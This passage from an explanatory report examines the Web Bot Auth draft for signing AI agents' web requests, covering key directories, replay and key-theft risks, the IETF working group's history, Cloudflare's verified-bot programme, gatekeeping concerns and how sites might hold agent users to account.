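| `created` and `expires` | The start and end of the signature's life, in seconds since 1970: here 19:42:07 to 20:42:07 UTC on 12 November 2026 |
| `keyid` | A code computed from the public key, which tells the site which key in the directory to use |
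| `tag` | The purpose of the signature, since other systems also use RFC 9421 |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The label `sig` ties the three lines together, which matters when a request carries more than one signature.

The agent signs a short text made from the listed parts, and not the request as a whole:

```
"@authority": hotel.example
"signature-agent";key="sig": "https://agentco.example"
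"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1794512527;expires=1794516127;
    keyid="h3Vw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The hotel site puts together the same text from the request it received, then checks the signature against it. If somebody had moved the expiry time to midnight, the site's text would differ from the agent's and the check would fail. But the text doesn't include the page or the User-Agent, so somebody could change Lisbon to Porto and the signature would still be valid.

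This example contains the minimum that Meunier and Major require. An agent can sign more, at a cost.

### Changing the address

The signed text doesn't include an IP address either, so the hotel site will still recognise AgentCo if it moves to another hosting company or sends its agent's requests from a phone. If AgentCo identified itself with a published list of addresses instead, it would have to update the list each time.

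The signature also survives a residential proxy. The television in Manchester passes along encrypted data that it can't decrypt, so the three extra lines reach the hotel site unchanged. The site can then identify the operator from the signature, even though the IP address is misleading. An operator that uses a proxy only to see British prices could sign its requests and remain identifiable, but one that uses a proxy to hide would leave the signature out.

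An agent on a customer's laptop can also sign requests, but AgentCo has to decide where to keep the private key. Meunier and Major specify only that the agent has access to the key when it makes a request. If AgentCo put one private key inside its app, a determined customer could extract it and sign anything in AgentCo's name. AgentCo could instead keep the key on its server and have the laptop request each signature, but this would add a delay and could reveal to AgentCo which sites its customer visits. Giving each laptop its own key would let sites track individual customers, which Meunier and Major advise against.

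Signatures are more likely to fail verification at the hotel company's end. Many sites have a front server that receives requests and passes them to a second server. If the front server rewrites the site's name or another signed part, the request that reaches the second server no longer matches what the agent signed. Sites usually avoid this by checking the signature at the front server.

### Why the identifier is a URL

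AgentCo should replace its keys from time to time, because the longer a key is in use, the more chances a thief has to steal it. If the hotel site identified AgentCo by its key, it would no longer recognize AgentCo after each replacement, and AgentCo would lose any higher rate limit or other permission it had earned. In Web Bot Auth, the site identifies AgentCo by the URL of its key directory, which stays the same when the keys change.

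To replace a key, AgentCo adds the new one to the directory before using it and removes the old one after it expires. In Meunier and Major's sample directory, a key lasts 30 days, and sites may keep their copy of the directory for one day.

A sender can write any URL in a request, just as it can write any User-Agent. The URL identifies the operator only after the site has fetched the directory and found a key there that verifies the request. Meunier and Major forbid sites to apply any policy to the URL before then. Otherwise, an impostor could get AgentCo blocked by sending thousands of badly signed requests that include AgentCo's URL.

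The site also has to ignore anything after a question mark in the URL. If `keys.json?a=1` and `keys.json?a=2` counted as different identifiers, one operator could create as many as it liked and get a separate rate limit for each.

AgentCo can publish its keys at a URL other than the fixed location, but a site can then infer less about the domain's owner from the URL. A company that hosts files for the public may have a customer who uploads keys, so a site that fetches them knows which company's server they came from but can't assume that the company stands behind them. Paths beginning with `.well-known` are reserved for whoever runs the domain, so keys published there have the backing of whoever runs it.

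### Looking up the right key

The site has to look up each key together with its URL. A site that stored keys by `keyid` alone would be open to this attack:

1. An impostor publishes a key at impostor.example and sends the hotel site a correctly signed request. The site stores the key.
2. The impostor then sends another request, signed with the same key but naming agentco.example in `Signature-Agent`.
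3. The site recognises the `keyid`, takes the key from its store and finds that the signature is valid. It records a visit from AgentCo.

AgentCo couldn't detect this or stop it, even by replacing its keys, because the site never fetches AgentCo's directory. A site that looks for the pair "agentco.example and this key" won't find it in its store, so it fetches AgentCo's directory and finds that the key isn't there.

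Jonathan Hoyland of Cloudflare warned at a working group meeting in November 2025 that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own URL, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. An impostor could copy AgentCo's public key into its own directory and try to take credit for AgentCo's good behaviour. But the impostor doesn't have the private key, and AgentCo's own requests name agentco.example in the signed text, so changing that name would invalidate the signature. The draft now closes a gap in this protection by requiring every signed request to include `Signature-Agent` and cover it with the signature. In early August, Meunier and Major had only recommended including it.

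An operator can also sign the directory with the private key for each public key listed in it, which proves that the operator holds those private keys and didn't copy the public ones from somebody else. Meunier and Major recommend this but don't require it when a site fetches the directory directly.

### Copying a signature

An impostor who can't forge a signature may be able to reuse one, which is called a replay. The signature in the example covers the name of the hotel site but not the page, so anyone who sees the request can put the same three lines on a request for a different page, or on a form that makes a booking. The check will succeed until 20:42. At ten requests a second, an impostor could send up to 36,000 requests in the hour, and the site would attribute them all to AgentCo.

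HTTPS hides the three lines from the television in Manchester and from anyone else along the route, but they might appear in the logs of the hotel site or of the company that filters its traffic. A copied signature is useless at any other site because the signed text names hotel.example.

An agent can reduce the danger by signing more of the request and setting an earlier expiry time. It can also add a nonce, a random value that it uses only once, so that the site can refuse any signature whose nonce it has already seen. The effect on the hotel search would be as follows:

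| What the agent signs | Lifetime | What a copied signature allows |
|---|---|---|
| Site name | 24 hours | Opening any page or submitting any form on the site for a day |
| Site name, method and path | 5 minutes | Searching for any city and any number of nights |
| Method and full address | 5 minutes | Repeating the same search |
| Method, full address and nonce | 5 minutes | Nothing, if the site has already recorded the nonce |

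The method is the type of request, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting a form. In the second row, "path" is a technical term that covers only `/search`, not the city and number of nights, which come after the question mark.

Each of these measures has a drawback. If a signature is tied to a particular page, the agent has to compute a new one for every page and send it in full each time. An agent that reuses one signature on the same connection can use compression to send it once and refer back to it afterwards. Signing the full address also causes failures if a server along the way reorders the search terms, so Meunier and Major suggest signing individual search terms instead. To protect a form's contents, the agent has to compute and sign a digest of them, which means holding the whole form in memory before sending it.

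A short signature lifetime causes trouble when clocks disagree. If the site's clock is six minutes ahead of the agent's, a five-minute signature has expired before it arrives. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, which is generous for a web request that takes a second or two. The sample request in the draft uses about three hours.

Nonces shift the work to the site, which has to store each one until the signature expires. A site that receives 1,000 signed requests a second would have to store 300,000 nonces if signatures last five minutes, and 86.4 million if they last a day. All its servers also have to share the record, or someone could use the same signature once at each of them. In early August, Meunier and Major's draft still included advice that agents add a nonce unless they had a good reason not to. They dropped this advice later that month and left the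 matter to RFC 9421, so a site's defence against replay depends more on what it asks agents to include.

Hoyland and Patton, a colleague at Cloudflare, proposed a different remedy. Patton wrote to the IETF's HTTP working group that they were concerned the signatures might not be secure enough for this use, and asked about tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. A copied signature would then fail on any other connection. But the signing software would need information from the encryption layer, which Meunier and Major's scheme doesn't require. A hotel site also couldn't check such a signature by itself if its filtering company handles the encrypted connection.

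### A stolen private key

Someone who steals AgentCo's private key can do much more than someone who copies a signature, because the thief can sign new requests to any site. AgentCo's only remedy is to remove the key from its directory. Meunier and Major define no way to announce that a key is no longer valid, so each site goes on accepting the stolen key until its copy of the directory expires, which could take a day with the settings in the sample directory.

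AgentCo could tell sites to fetch the directory every five minutes. This would shorten the period of danger but increase the load on AgentCo's server and make any outage there more disruptive. Meunier and Major limit this disruption by telling sites not to discard a stored key just because a fetch failed. Otherwise, a fault at AgentCo could cause sites everywhere to discard its keys at once.

They also describe short signature lifetimes as "the only lever that acts faster" than removing the key. That is true for copied signatures, but it's hard to see how short lifetimes help against a thief who has the key, since the thief chooses the expiry time and can sign again when a signature expires.

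A separate draft, Signature-Key, may offer better protection against key theft. In their early August version, Meunier and Major described it as a scheme in which a long-lived key signs short-lived ones. AgentCo could keep the long-lived key off the servers that run its agents, so anyone who broke into them would get only a key that would soon expire. In February, Pauly (2026) asked the HTTP working group whether it wanted to adopt Signature-Key.

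### Two signatures on one request

When an agent uses a rented remote browser, its operator and the browser firm can both sign the request. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent asks a remote browser to fetch a page and signs the method, the site's name, the path and its own `Signature-Agent` entry. The browser uses its own key to sign the same parts, along with its own `Signature-Agent` entry and the three entries that make up the agent's signature.

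The browser has to sign everything that the agent signed, as well as the agent's signature. Otherwise, someone could copy both signatures from one request to another, and the browser's signature would still appear to cover the combination. If the browser has changed something that the agent signed, it must not sign the agent's signature.

The site checks the two signatures separately. If both are valid, they show that the browser firm forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, so the site has two operators to contact instead of one. They don't prove that Alice's agent authorised the browser to do this. A browser firm could produce the same result with a signature copied from elsewhere, until that signature expired. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other documents.

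### What does a valid signature prove?

Meunier and Major write that a valid signature proves that "a holder of a key that URL publishes signed the covered message". For the hotel search, this means someone with one of AgentCo's private keys signed a text containing the names hotel.example and agentco.example, and a one-hour period.

If the site's log shows a booking with this signature attached, the signature proves only that AgentCo's software signed some request to the site during that hour. It doesn't prove that AgentCo's agent made the booking, because the signed text doesn't include any details of the booking. An operator that might have to answer for a particular action, or deny it, therefore has a good reason to sign the request's method, its full address and a digest of any form. The site would also have to keep a copy of the public key, since AgentCo may have removed it from the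 directory by the time anyone asks.

A valid signature doesn't show that AgentCo is honest, or even who AgentCo is. Anybody can register a domain and publish a key there, including a fraudster who picks a name resembling a well-known company's. A signature from chatgpt.com is informative because people already know who runs that domain. If the domain was registered yesterday, the signature only lets the site reliably link requests to an operator it knows nothing about. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares such a system to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it, but when the domain is unfamiliar, the site may not even know who is at the door.

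The signature also doesn't identify the user. AgentCo's agent signs the search the same way for the woman in Leeds as for any other customer, so the signature doesn't show that she asked for the search or agreed to pay for a room. It doesn't identify the AI model either. Operators can still separate their own products. Meunier and Major advise an operator with two agents that sites should tell apart to give each one its own keys and directory.

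The biggest limitation is that AgentCo can abandon its URL. If the hotel site blocks agentco.example for scraping, the company can register another domain, publish a new key and return under a new identity. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this. They write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

A block affects some operators much more than others. An operator with a good reputation and a raised rate limit would lose both if it changed its URL to escape a block, so the threat of one gives it a reason to behave. An operator with no reputation would lose only the price of a domain. A site can ensure that a new URL brings no advantage by treating unknown signers no better than unsigned visitors.

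### From two drafts to a working group

On 14 May 2025, Meunier (2025) told the IETF's HTTP working group about two drafts, one on the key directory and one on how agents would sign their requests. The IETF held a preparatory meeting in July and chartered a Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October.

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page covers crawlers, web archivers, link checkers and AI agents that act for people. It excludes authenticating those people and tracking bots' reputations. It also excludes distinguishing human visitors from bots that don't take part, so the group isn't trying to solve the detection problem. The charter set an April 2026 deadline for submitting two kinds of specification to the steering group that approves internet standards. One kind was to define how bots authenticate themselves, and the other how they give sites more information about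 their operators. Advice on running the system was due in August.

The working group's first meeting after that, in Montréal on 4 November 2025, went badly for the proposal. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell asked the group to define the problem before discussing solutions, and the chairs dropped the detailed presentations. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, which tests products and runs a bot to see the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices. He also feared that signatures would create a fast lane for wealthy operators. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour. David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

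Gillmor's price-checking example is a serious objection to mandatory signing, but not to optional signing. Under Meunier and Major's draft, Consumer Reports could leave its requests unsigned, and they write that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature. How well this protects Consumer Reports depends on how sites treat unsigned visitors, which the draft leaves up to them. Cooper's question is harder to dismiss, because a URL helps a site predict behaviour only if the same operator keeps using it and the site keeps a record of what happened.

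The group later considered an alternative, Rescorla and Barnes's proposal to give vetted bots anonymous credentials. Its agenda for 22 July 2026 allotted 40 minutes to this proposal and 40 to the signature draft (IETF, 2026).

Meanwhile, the signature draft kept changing. Major joined as a co-author in March 2026. The August revision included the key directory, which had been separate, and made the URL the main identifier instead of the key. The format of the `Signature-Agent` line had also changed by then. Some operators still send the old format, so a site that wants to recognise every operator has to accept both.

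The working group adopted Meunier and Major's draft on 1 September 2026, more than four months after its deadline for finishing it. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it. In early December, the September version was still the latest, and the IETF record showed no sign that the draft had gone to the steering group. The draft will expire on 5 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

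By then the draft may also need new cryptography. *Upgrading Fediverse Cryptography* (Prodromou, 2026) reports that in December the US National Security Agency advised moving now to post-quantum algorithms, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. RSA and Ed25519, the two signature methods in Meunier and Major's examples, are not post-quantum. Changing keys is easy in Web Bot Auth because the URL stays the same, but the signatures would be much longer. An Ed25519 signature takes up 64 bytes, while the shortest kind in ML-DSA, a US post-quantum standard, takes up 2,420. An agent that signed every page request separately would have to send the longer signature each time.

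## Who signs requests, who checks them, and what becomes of the rest?

Companies began using Web Bot Auth before the IETF's working group adopted it. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare started accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity on 1 July 2025, fourteen months before the adoption. Several large operators now sign requests, though at least two, Google and Meta, sign only some of theirs.

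OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing requests. Google signs a subset of the requests from Google-Agent, under the name agent.bot.goog, and published instructions for checking the signatures in May 2026. But Rijo reports that Google calls the system experimental and advises sites to keep relying on address and DNS checks, with signatures as a supplement.

Other signers rent browsers to developers. When Cloudflare announced its first group of signed agents in August 2025, Lee named Browserbase and Anchor Browser alongside ChatGPT agent and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which hosts agents for developers, signs those agents' browser traffic with the service's own key. Amazon plans to offer keys for individual customers, but until then a site can't tell from the signature which customer sent a request.

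In *Showing up on the web with agent identity*, Browserbase explains that it used to call its approach "stealth", which meant generating believable fingerprints and handling captchas so that each session looked real. It now prefers "identity". Its "Verified" browsers keep a consistent appearance across sessions and connect that appearance to Web Bot Auth. This is an improvement for sites that check Web Bot Auth signatures, but other sites may just see a more convincing browser.

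### Meta's unannounced test

Meta's personal agent, Muse, browses and shops for people from cloud servers, and until October 2026 its requests didn't identify it. Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, then noticed signatures on some of its requests. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that the signing began around 12 October and also covered Meta-WebIndexer, one of Meta's crawlers. Meta hadn't announced the change, and at the end of October its public documentation still described only address checks.

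Segura wrote that DataDome saw "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, but gave no count or percentage. He inferred from the traffic that Meta was "testing", and concluded that sites still needed fingerprinting to recognise the unsigned requests. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but the conclusion is reasonable because sites can't use signatures to identify unsigned requests.

Segura's "small number" and Google's "subset" are too vague to show what share of Meta's or Google's traffic is signed, let alone what share of all bot traffic. HUMAN Security's figures for August 2026 allow a rough guess about agents. Two local agents, Comet and Claude's Chrome extension, produced about 63% of the agent traffic it recognised. If neither signs its requests, at most about 37% of that traffic could be signed, and the true share would be lower if cloud agents sign as selectively as Google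 and Meta do.

### Who checks?

Most sites that check signatures probably leave the work to a company that filters their traffic. Cloudflare checks them across its network, and Rijo reports that Vercel, Shopify and Stytch have added support. DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. Amazon's website firewall, AWS WAF, added signature checking in November 2025 and lets verified AI agents through by default, according to *The Bot Authentication Protocol Explained*, a guide on a personal blog.

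These services don't all check the same things. Cloudflare keeps no record of nonces, so it can't use them to detect a copied signature, and it recommends that signatures expire after about a minute. An impostor sending ten requests a second could reuse a copied signature for 600 requests in that time, compared with 36,000 if it lasted an hour. Cloudflare's guide also says that it accepts only Ed25519 signatures. An operator that signs with RSA, the other method in Meunier and Major's examples, could follow the draft and still go unrecognised at every site behind Cloudflare.

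### Cloudflare's list of verified bots

A site learns little from a valid signature if it doesn't recognize the domain, so many sites rely on somebody else's list of operators. Cloudflare's list is especially influential because so many sites use its network.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a listed bot to identify itself honestly and to avoid abusive behavior, which includes obeying robots.txt and keeping to a reasonable request rate. A bot can identify itself with a signature, a published list of IP addresses and a stable User-Agent, or reverse DNS, so it can be Verified without signing its requests.

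Signed agents were originally a separate class from verified bots. Lee defined them as agents that are generally directed by users, run on a platform that signs their requests, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare's Browser Rendering is a remote browser that customers control, so it was a signed agent and couldn't be a verified bot. Cloudflare's URL Scanner runs on Browser Rendering, but only Cloudflare directs it and it has its own signature, so it qualified as a verified bot.

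In July 2026, Cloudflare merged the two classes, which it now distinguishes by the labels "direct" and "intermediary." It also stopped letting every verified bot through automatically, and The Decoder reports that a bot's category now determines whether it gets in. A site might, for example, admit search crawlers but refuse crawlers that collect training data. Since August, operators have been able to declare how their bots use content and track their applications in a dashboard, described in Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026). In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced separate controls for personal agents.

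### Does a verified bot keep its promises?

A bot can qualify for the list and then start misbehaving, and its signature will still be valid. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (16 October 2026) introduced a system for checking bots after approval. It checks whether a bot obeys robots.txt and slows down when a site returns HTTP 429 ("Too Many Requests"), the code sent to visitors that exceed a rate limit.

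Cloudflare turns these observations into a "trust band", a range showing how consistently the bot respects sites' wishes and what behaviour the rating is based on. The system is already running inside the company, according to Rijo (2026) in *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules*. A bot that keeps ignoring the rules will fall to a lower band. Cloudflare plans to publish the bands on Radar, its public site for internet statistics, and later to let each customer decide how low a band to accept, but has set no date for that.

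A bot that breaks the rules can already be removed altogether. Cloudflare's examples of violations include traffic that doesn't match the bot's stated purpose and an AI crawler ignoring a site's request to wait between visits. Trust bands would allow a milder response and let site owners read the reason for it.

Both measurements may be hard to interpret when users direct the bot. Cloudflare expects verified bots to obey robots.txt, but OpenAI and Google don't promise this for fetches that users request, so a strict check could mark down an agent for doing what its operator openly says it does. The 429 check has a different problem. If 5,000 people send AgentCo's agent to the hotel site and one session receives a 429, it may not reach the other sessions. AgentCo's traffic will slow down only if AgentCo relays it to all of them.

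Even with better measurement, a system that rates PerplexityBot by PerplexityBot's own requests would miss the undeclared visits that Cloudflare complained about when it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025. Rijo's suggestion that the new system could in principle catch the same behaviour earlier therefore seems only partly right. To count the undeclared visits against Perplexity, Cloudflare would first have to show that Perplexity sent them, and Perplexity disputed most of them.

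### What can a site conclude from a missing signature?

Meunier and Major's draft says that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender, which is almost exactly true for an ordinary request. Suppose the hotel site receives 60,000 requests from people, whose browsers don't sign, and 40,000 from bots, of which 2,000 are signed. Before looking for a signature, the site would put the chance that a request came from a bot at 40%. Among the 98,000 unsigned requests, 38,000 come from bots, so the chance falls only to 38.8%.

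It is different when an unsigned request names an operator that signs. Suppose the site receives 1,000 genuine requests from AgentCo and 1,000 from impostors who have copied its User-Agent. The value of a missing signature then depends on how many of its own requests AgentCo signs:

| Share AgentCo signs | Genuine but unsigned | Forged | Forged share of the unsigned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
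| 5% | 950 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 50% | 500 | 1,000 | 67% |
| 99% | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

If an operator signs only a few of its requests, sites can recognise those few but get almost no help in rejecting impostors, because an unsigned request may still be genuine. This is a good reason for Google's advice to keep checking IP addresses. An operator that signed every request, and said so publicly, would be much harder to impersonate. Neither signatures nor address checks help sites identify a program that presents itself as Chrome.

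### How optional signing could become compulsory

The draft doesn't require anyone to sign, but sites can still turn away bots that don't. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends the rule "No signature, no entry" for agents that ask to do something consequential.

A site can't apply that rule to all its visitors without locking out everyone who uses an ordinary browser, so it still has to detect which visitors are bots first. The rule would catch a small archive whose crawler announces itself but doesn't sign its requests, while missing a scraper that passes for Chrome. It would also miss an agent in the browser of the woman in Leeds. Loosemore acknowledges that a service may be unable to distinguish such an agent from the customer, which is why the briefing also recommends limits on what any visitor can do.

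Signing could become compulsory in practice without a ban on unsigned requests. The IETF minutes of the working group's November 2025 meeting record Martin Thomson describing the problem as one of reputation and of being able to offer bots better service. Suppose the hotel site starts by allowing 60 searches an hour from each unsigned address and 600 from each operator it recognises. A price-comparison bot that needs 50 an hour has no reason to sign. If the site then comes under heavy scraping and cuts the unsigned limit to 6, the bot has to sign, give up or find more addresses.

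A filtering company could have the same effect on many sites at once by changing its requirements. Cloudflare still accepts IP address lists and reverse DNS to verify bots, but according to Rijo, its original 2025 proposal argued for abandoning addresses as a sign of identity. If Cloudflare stopped accepting these methods, every verified bot would have to sign its requests or lose its verified status.

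Sites may also confuse or deceive unsigned bots instead of just refusing them. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe measures that Cloudflare planned to offer site owners towards the end of 2026. One randomly blocks, challenges or admits suspected bots, so that their developers can't easily work out the rules. Another sends unauthorised bots into a maze of AI-generated pages or gives them false content, such as fake prices. Cloudflare also planned a queue for well-behaved bots, such as shopping agents that users direct.

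Fake prices would be a serious problem for Consumer Reports, whose bot has to look like an anonymous shopper to do its job. A shop that only suspected a visitor was an unsigned bot could show it fake prices, and the bot might have no way to tell. If the detector made a mistake, a real customer might see the fake prices too.

### The argument over gatekeepers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports protecting sites from bots that overload them but objects to cryptographic identification, which it says would let sites block "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid" (EFF, 2026). If sites admitted only bots on an approved list, they could demand licence fees, and researchers, archivists and start-ups that couldn't pay would lose access.

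Nottingham's use-cases draft gives this objection some support by separating the ways sites want to use signatures. Stopping overload isn't very controversial, and it doesn't require a site to know who a bot is, because the problem is the rate of requests. Controlling which bots may enter is disputed, and allow lists and block lists do depend on identity. Nottingham adds that a site could instead admit bots that meet a condition, such as being non-profit or having a third-party certificate, without necessarily learning who they are.

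The draft also records the fear that bots in general might eventually have to authenticate, which would make new ones harder to introduce and could make some markets more centralised. Kevin O'Connor told the November 2025 meeting that he expected the overall effect on the ecosystem to be negative.

Defenders of signing can reply that it is open to everyone, since AgentCo can publish a key without anyone's permission and any site can check its signatures without going through Cloudflare. Nottingham points out that this could especially help small operators, because a bot on rented servers could keep its reputation when its addresses change. Large operators have less to gain. Nottingham questioned on the group's mailing list whether sites could easily maintain lists of good bots' addresses. Greg Lindahl of Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives web pages, replied in December 2025 that such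 lists were readily available for many of the larger bots, and linked to 16 lists from nine organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Apple.

Lindahl's point also weakens part of EFF's case. Sites can already admit a few well-known bots by address and refuse all others, and they could still do so if the IETF abandoned signatures. But signatures make a long, detailed list much easier to enforce, and they make it easier to charge crawlers for access. Cloudflare launched a private test of such charges on the same day it began accepting signatures, and Rijo observes that a site has to identify a crawler before it can charge it.

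Open keys don't answer the complaint about approval as well. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* praises the signatures but criticises what Cloudflare has built on them. To earn a label that sites widely trust, an operator has to apply to Cloudflare, satisfy its policy and send enough traffic. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, because Cloudflare otherwise couldn't find the bot in its sampled data. Under that rule, a researcher who checked 200 prices a day wouldn't have qualified, even with every request signed correctly. The requirements Cloudflare published in July 2026 don't mention a minimum. Its directory also has categories for archives and academic research, but the examples include the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress, which are large operators.

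Cloudflare has another conflict of interest, since it runs the list, sells filtering to sites and rents out a browser that is on the list. None of this is evidence that it has favoured its own product, but a competing browser company has to ask it for approval.

One possible remedy is for sites to use several lists. In October 2025, Cloudflare and Amazon's AgentCore published a registry format, a standard way to list operators' key directories so that sites don't have to find each one separately. Agent Community wants a neutral directory that doesn't depend on any one company's registry, and a common format would make one easier to build. But if most sites keep their filtering company's default list, an archive that appears only on a university's list will gain very little.

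The working group's charter calls for care "to avoid architectural bottlenecks" and requires the group's advice on running the system to address the effects on the web's openness. The group missed its August deadline for that advice. Bots' reputations are outside the group's scope, so companies such as Cloudflare will continue to judge them under their own rules.

A small developer can avoid applying for approval by renting a browser from a company already on the list. The hotel site then receives a request signed by Browserbase, for example, but sent by a developer the hotel doesn't know, for a customer it can't identify. Cloudflare calls this "transitive trust" and warns that a site may trust the browser company without trusting everyone who uses its browsers. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user so that sites can apply their rules to whoever is ultimately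 responsible for a request.

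## How can a site hold the person behind an agent to account?

To apply its rules to end users, a site must first be able to tell them apart. Suppose one of AgentCo's five million customers disputes a hotel booking. AgentCo signs every customer's requests in the same way, so the hotel still needs to find out whose booking it was and whether that person allowed it. If the customer is a fraudster, the hotel also needs a way to refuse that customer and keep serving the rest.

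### Cloudflare's rule for intermediaries

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) is a position paper about this gap. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that the paper lists 14 problems agents cause for sites, from disputed purchases to articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the ads. The paper also sets out a four-level scale of user identity and announces a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare didn't name the coalition's members.

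The paper is built on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle, which is that the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, should stay the same when an agent comes between them. A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold to account someone who sends an agent as if that person had visited directly. The agent and its operator should be accountable too, because an agent can do things that no person could, such as working around the clock on many tasks at once. Cloudflare intends the principle mainly for cloud agents, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, and treats local agents separately.

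Sites have long had the cruder option of blocking an intermediary, such as a VPN, and asking its users to switch it off. Cloudflare argues that this will stop working once most traffic comes from agents. Rijo points out that the paper gives neither a date for this forecast nor a figure for agent traffic today. But the argument doesn't depend on the forecast, because a hotel that blocked intermediaries would start losing bookings long before agents made up most of its traffic.

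The principle makes sense for a disputed booking. A customer who books by hand gives the hotel a name and a card, and there is no obvious reason why sending software should excuse her from that. It works less well for advertising, because a person who visits directly can ignore or block the advertisements. Sites may also not welcome its effect on searches. Someone who searches for a hotel by hand usually doesn't have to say who she is, so under the principle her agent shouldn't have to either.

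### An identifier for one account

Rijo describes three controls that Cloudflare's customers could already use when the paper came out. They can see which agents visit, block some of them only on pages that carry advertisements, and act against a single abusive user of a shared agent. The last of these relies on the Hashed User ID, which Lee, in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection*, introduced as a defence against fraud by people and bots alike. It works like this:

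1. Somebody logs in to the hotel site, by hand or through an agent. The login request passes through Cloudflare, which filters the hotel's traffic.
2. Cloudflare computes a code from the username, using a calculation specific to the hotel's domain.
3. The hotel's staff see the code in a dashboard, along with the countries and browsers the account has used. They can write a rule that blocks or challenges it.
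4. The next login with the same username produces the same code, whatever address it comes from.

A site can therefore recognise a fraudster at each login even if he keeps changing exit nodes. To avoid being recognised, he needs a new account that looks credible, and Cloudflare offers separate checks for throwaway email addresses to make that harder. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) describes a dashboard the company added in October 2026 for investigating and blocking abusive accounts.

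The hotel can work out which customer a code belongs to, because it has its own list of usernames and Cloudflare can pass the code along to its server. Two sites can't match their codes, because the same username gives a different code at each, though they could still compare email addresses directly if both have them. Cloudflare handles the usernames at every site that turns the feature on, so the separation between those sites depends on Cloudflare doing what it says. Lee writes that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the usernames as part of this service.

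Whether someone can recover an email address from the code also depends on the exact method. Lee describes the code as a hash, the output of a calculation that nobody can practically run backwards, while Cloudflare's product documentation, *Account Abuse Protection*, mentions both hashing and encryption. Anyone with the key can decrypt an encrypted address. Someone with a list of email addresses can also identify a hashed one by hashing each address on the list and looking for a match, unless the calculation includes a secret they don't have. Neither description gives the formula.

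The Hashed User ID works well against abuse from a single account. If one of the many people sharing a cloud agent keeps reserving rooms and cancelling them, the hotel can block that account alone. The ID helps much less against someone who uses the agent to test stolen passwords. An attacker who tries 1,000 accounts once each produces 1,000 different codes, all belonging to the victims, so blocking those codes would lock the victims out.

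The code also depends on a login, and someone who only searches has given no username. Most of the agent activity that HUMAN Security recorded was searching and looking at products. According to Cloudflare's documentation, its fraud detections run on login and sign-up requests, so the hotel would need its own session cookie to connect a later booking to the login. The feature is opt-in and, during early access, open only to Cloudflare's enterprise customers for bot management. Any site can do something similar by closing an abusive account. Cloudflare mostly adds convenience, because its filter can stop the account before the request reaches the site.

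### What would a customer sign?

Knowing the account doesn't settle whether its owner allowed the booking. For that the hotel needs evidence of delegation, a user's grant of authority to an agent in a form that a site can check. Suppose the woman in Leeds asks AgentCo's agent to book two nights in Lisbon for no more than £300. AgentCo could turn her request into a short grant like this invented one:

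```
agent:    https://agentco.example
site:     hotel.example
action:   book one room in Lisbon for two nights
limit:    £300 in total, one booking
expires:  22:00 on 12 November 2026
```

The purchase would then go as follows:

1. Her phone shows her the grant. She approves it with a fingerprint, and the phone signs it with a private key that never leaves the phone.
2. The agent finds a room for £280 and sends the hotel the booking, the grant and a means of payment. It signs the whole request with AgentCo's key.
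3. The hotel checks her signature on the grant and AgentCo's on the request. It makes sure that AgentCo is the agent she named, that the booking is within her limits, and that nobody has used or cancelled the grant.
4. The hotel books the room and sends her a receipt directly. It keeps the grant, the signed request and a copy of the receipt.

Step 3 works only if the hotel knows that the key is hers. She could register it while logged in to her account, or a bank or card network could confirm that it belongs to her.

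The stored records are useful when she complains:

| Her complaint | What the hotel looks up | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| She never sent an agent | Whether her key signed a grant | If it did, she is mistaken or someone else used her phone |
| She said £300 and the agent spent £420 | The limit in the grant | If it says £300, the hotel should have refused. If it says £500, AgentCo wrote down the wrong limit and she approved it |
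| She wanted a quiet room | Nothing, since the grant doesn't mention noise | The dispute is between her and AgentCo |

The last row matters most in practice, because people don't list everything they care about. Loosemore calls turning a person's instruction into limits that another organisation can check "the genuinely new problem". A solution also shouldn't require the organisation to know more about the person than it needs to. A very detailed grant would settle more disputes, but the hotel would also learn from it that she was willing to pay £300 for a room it might have sold her for £280.

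### What Visa and Mastercard built

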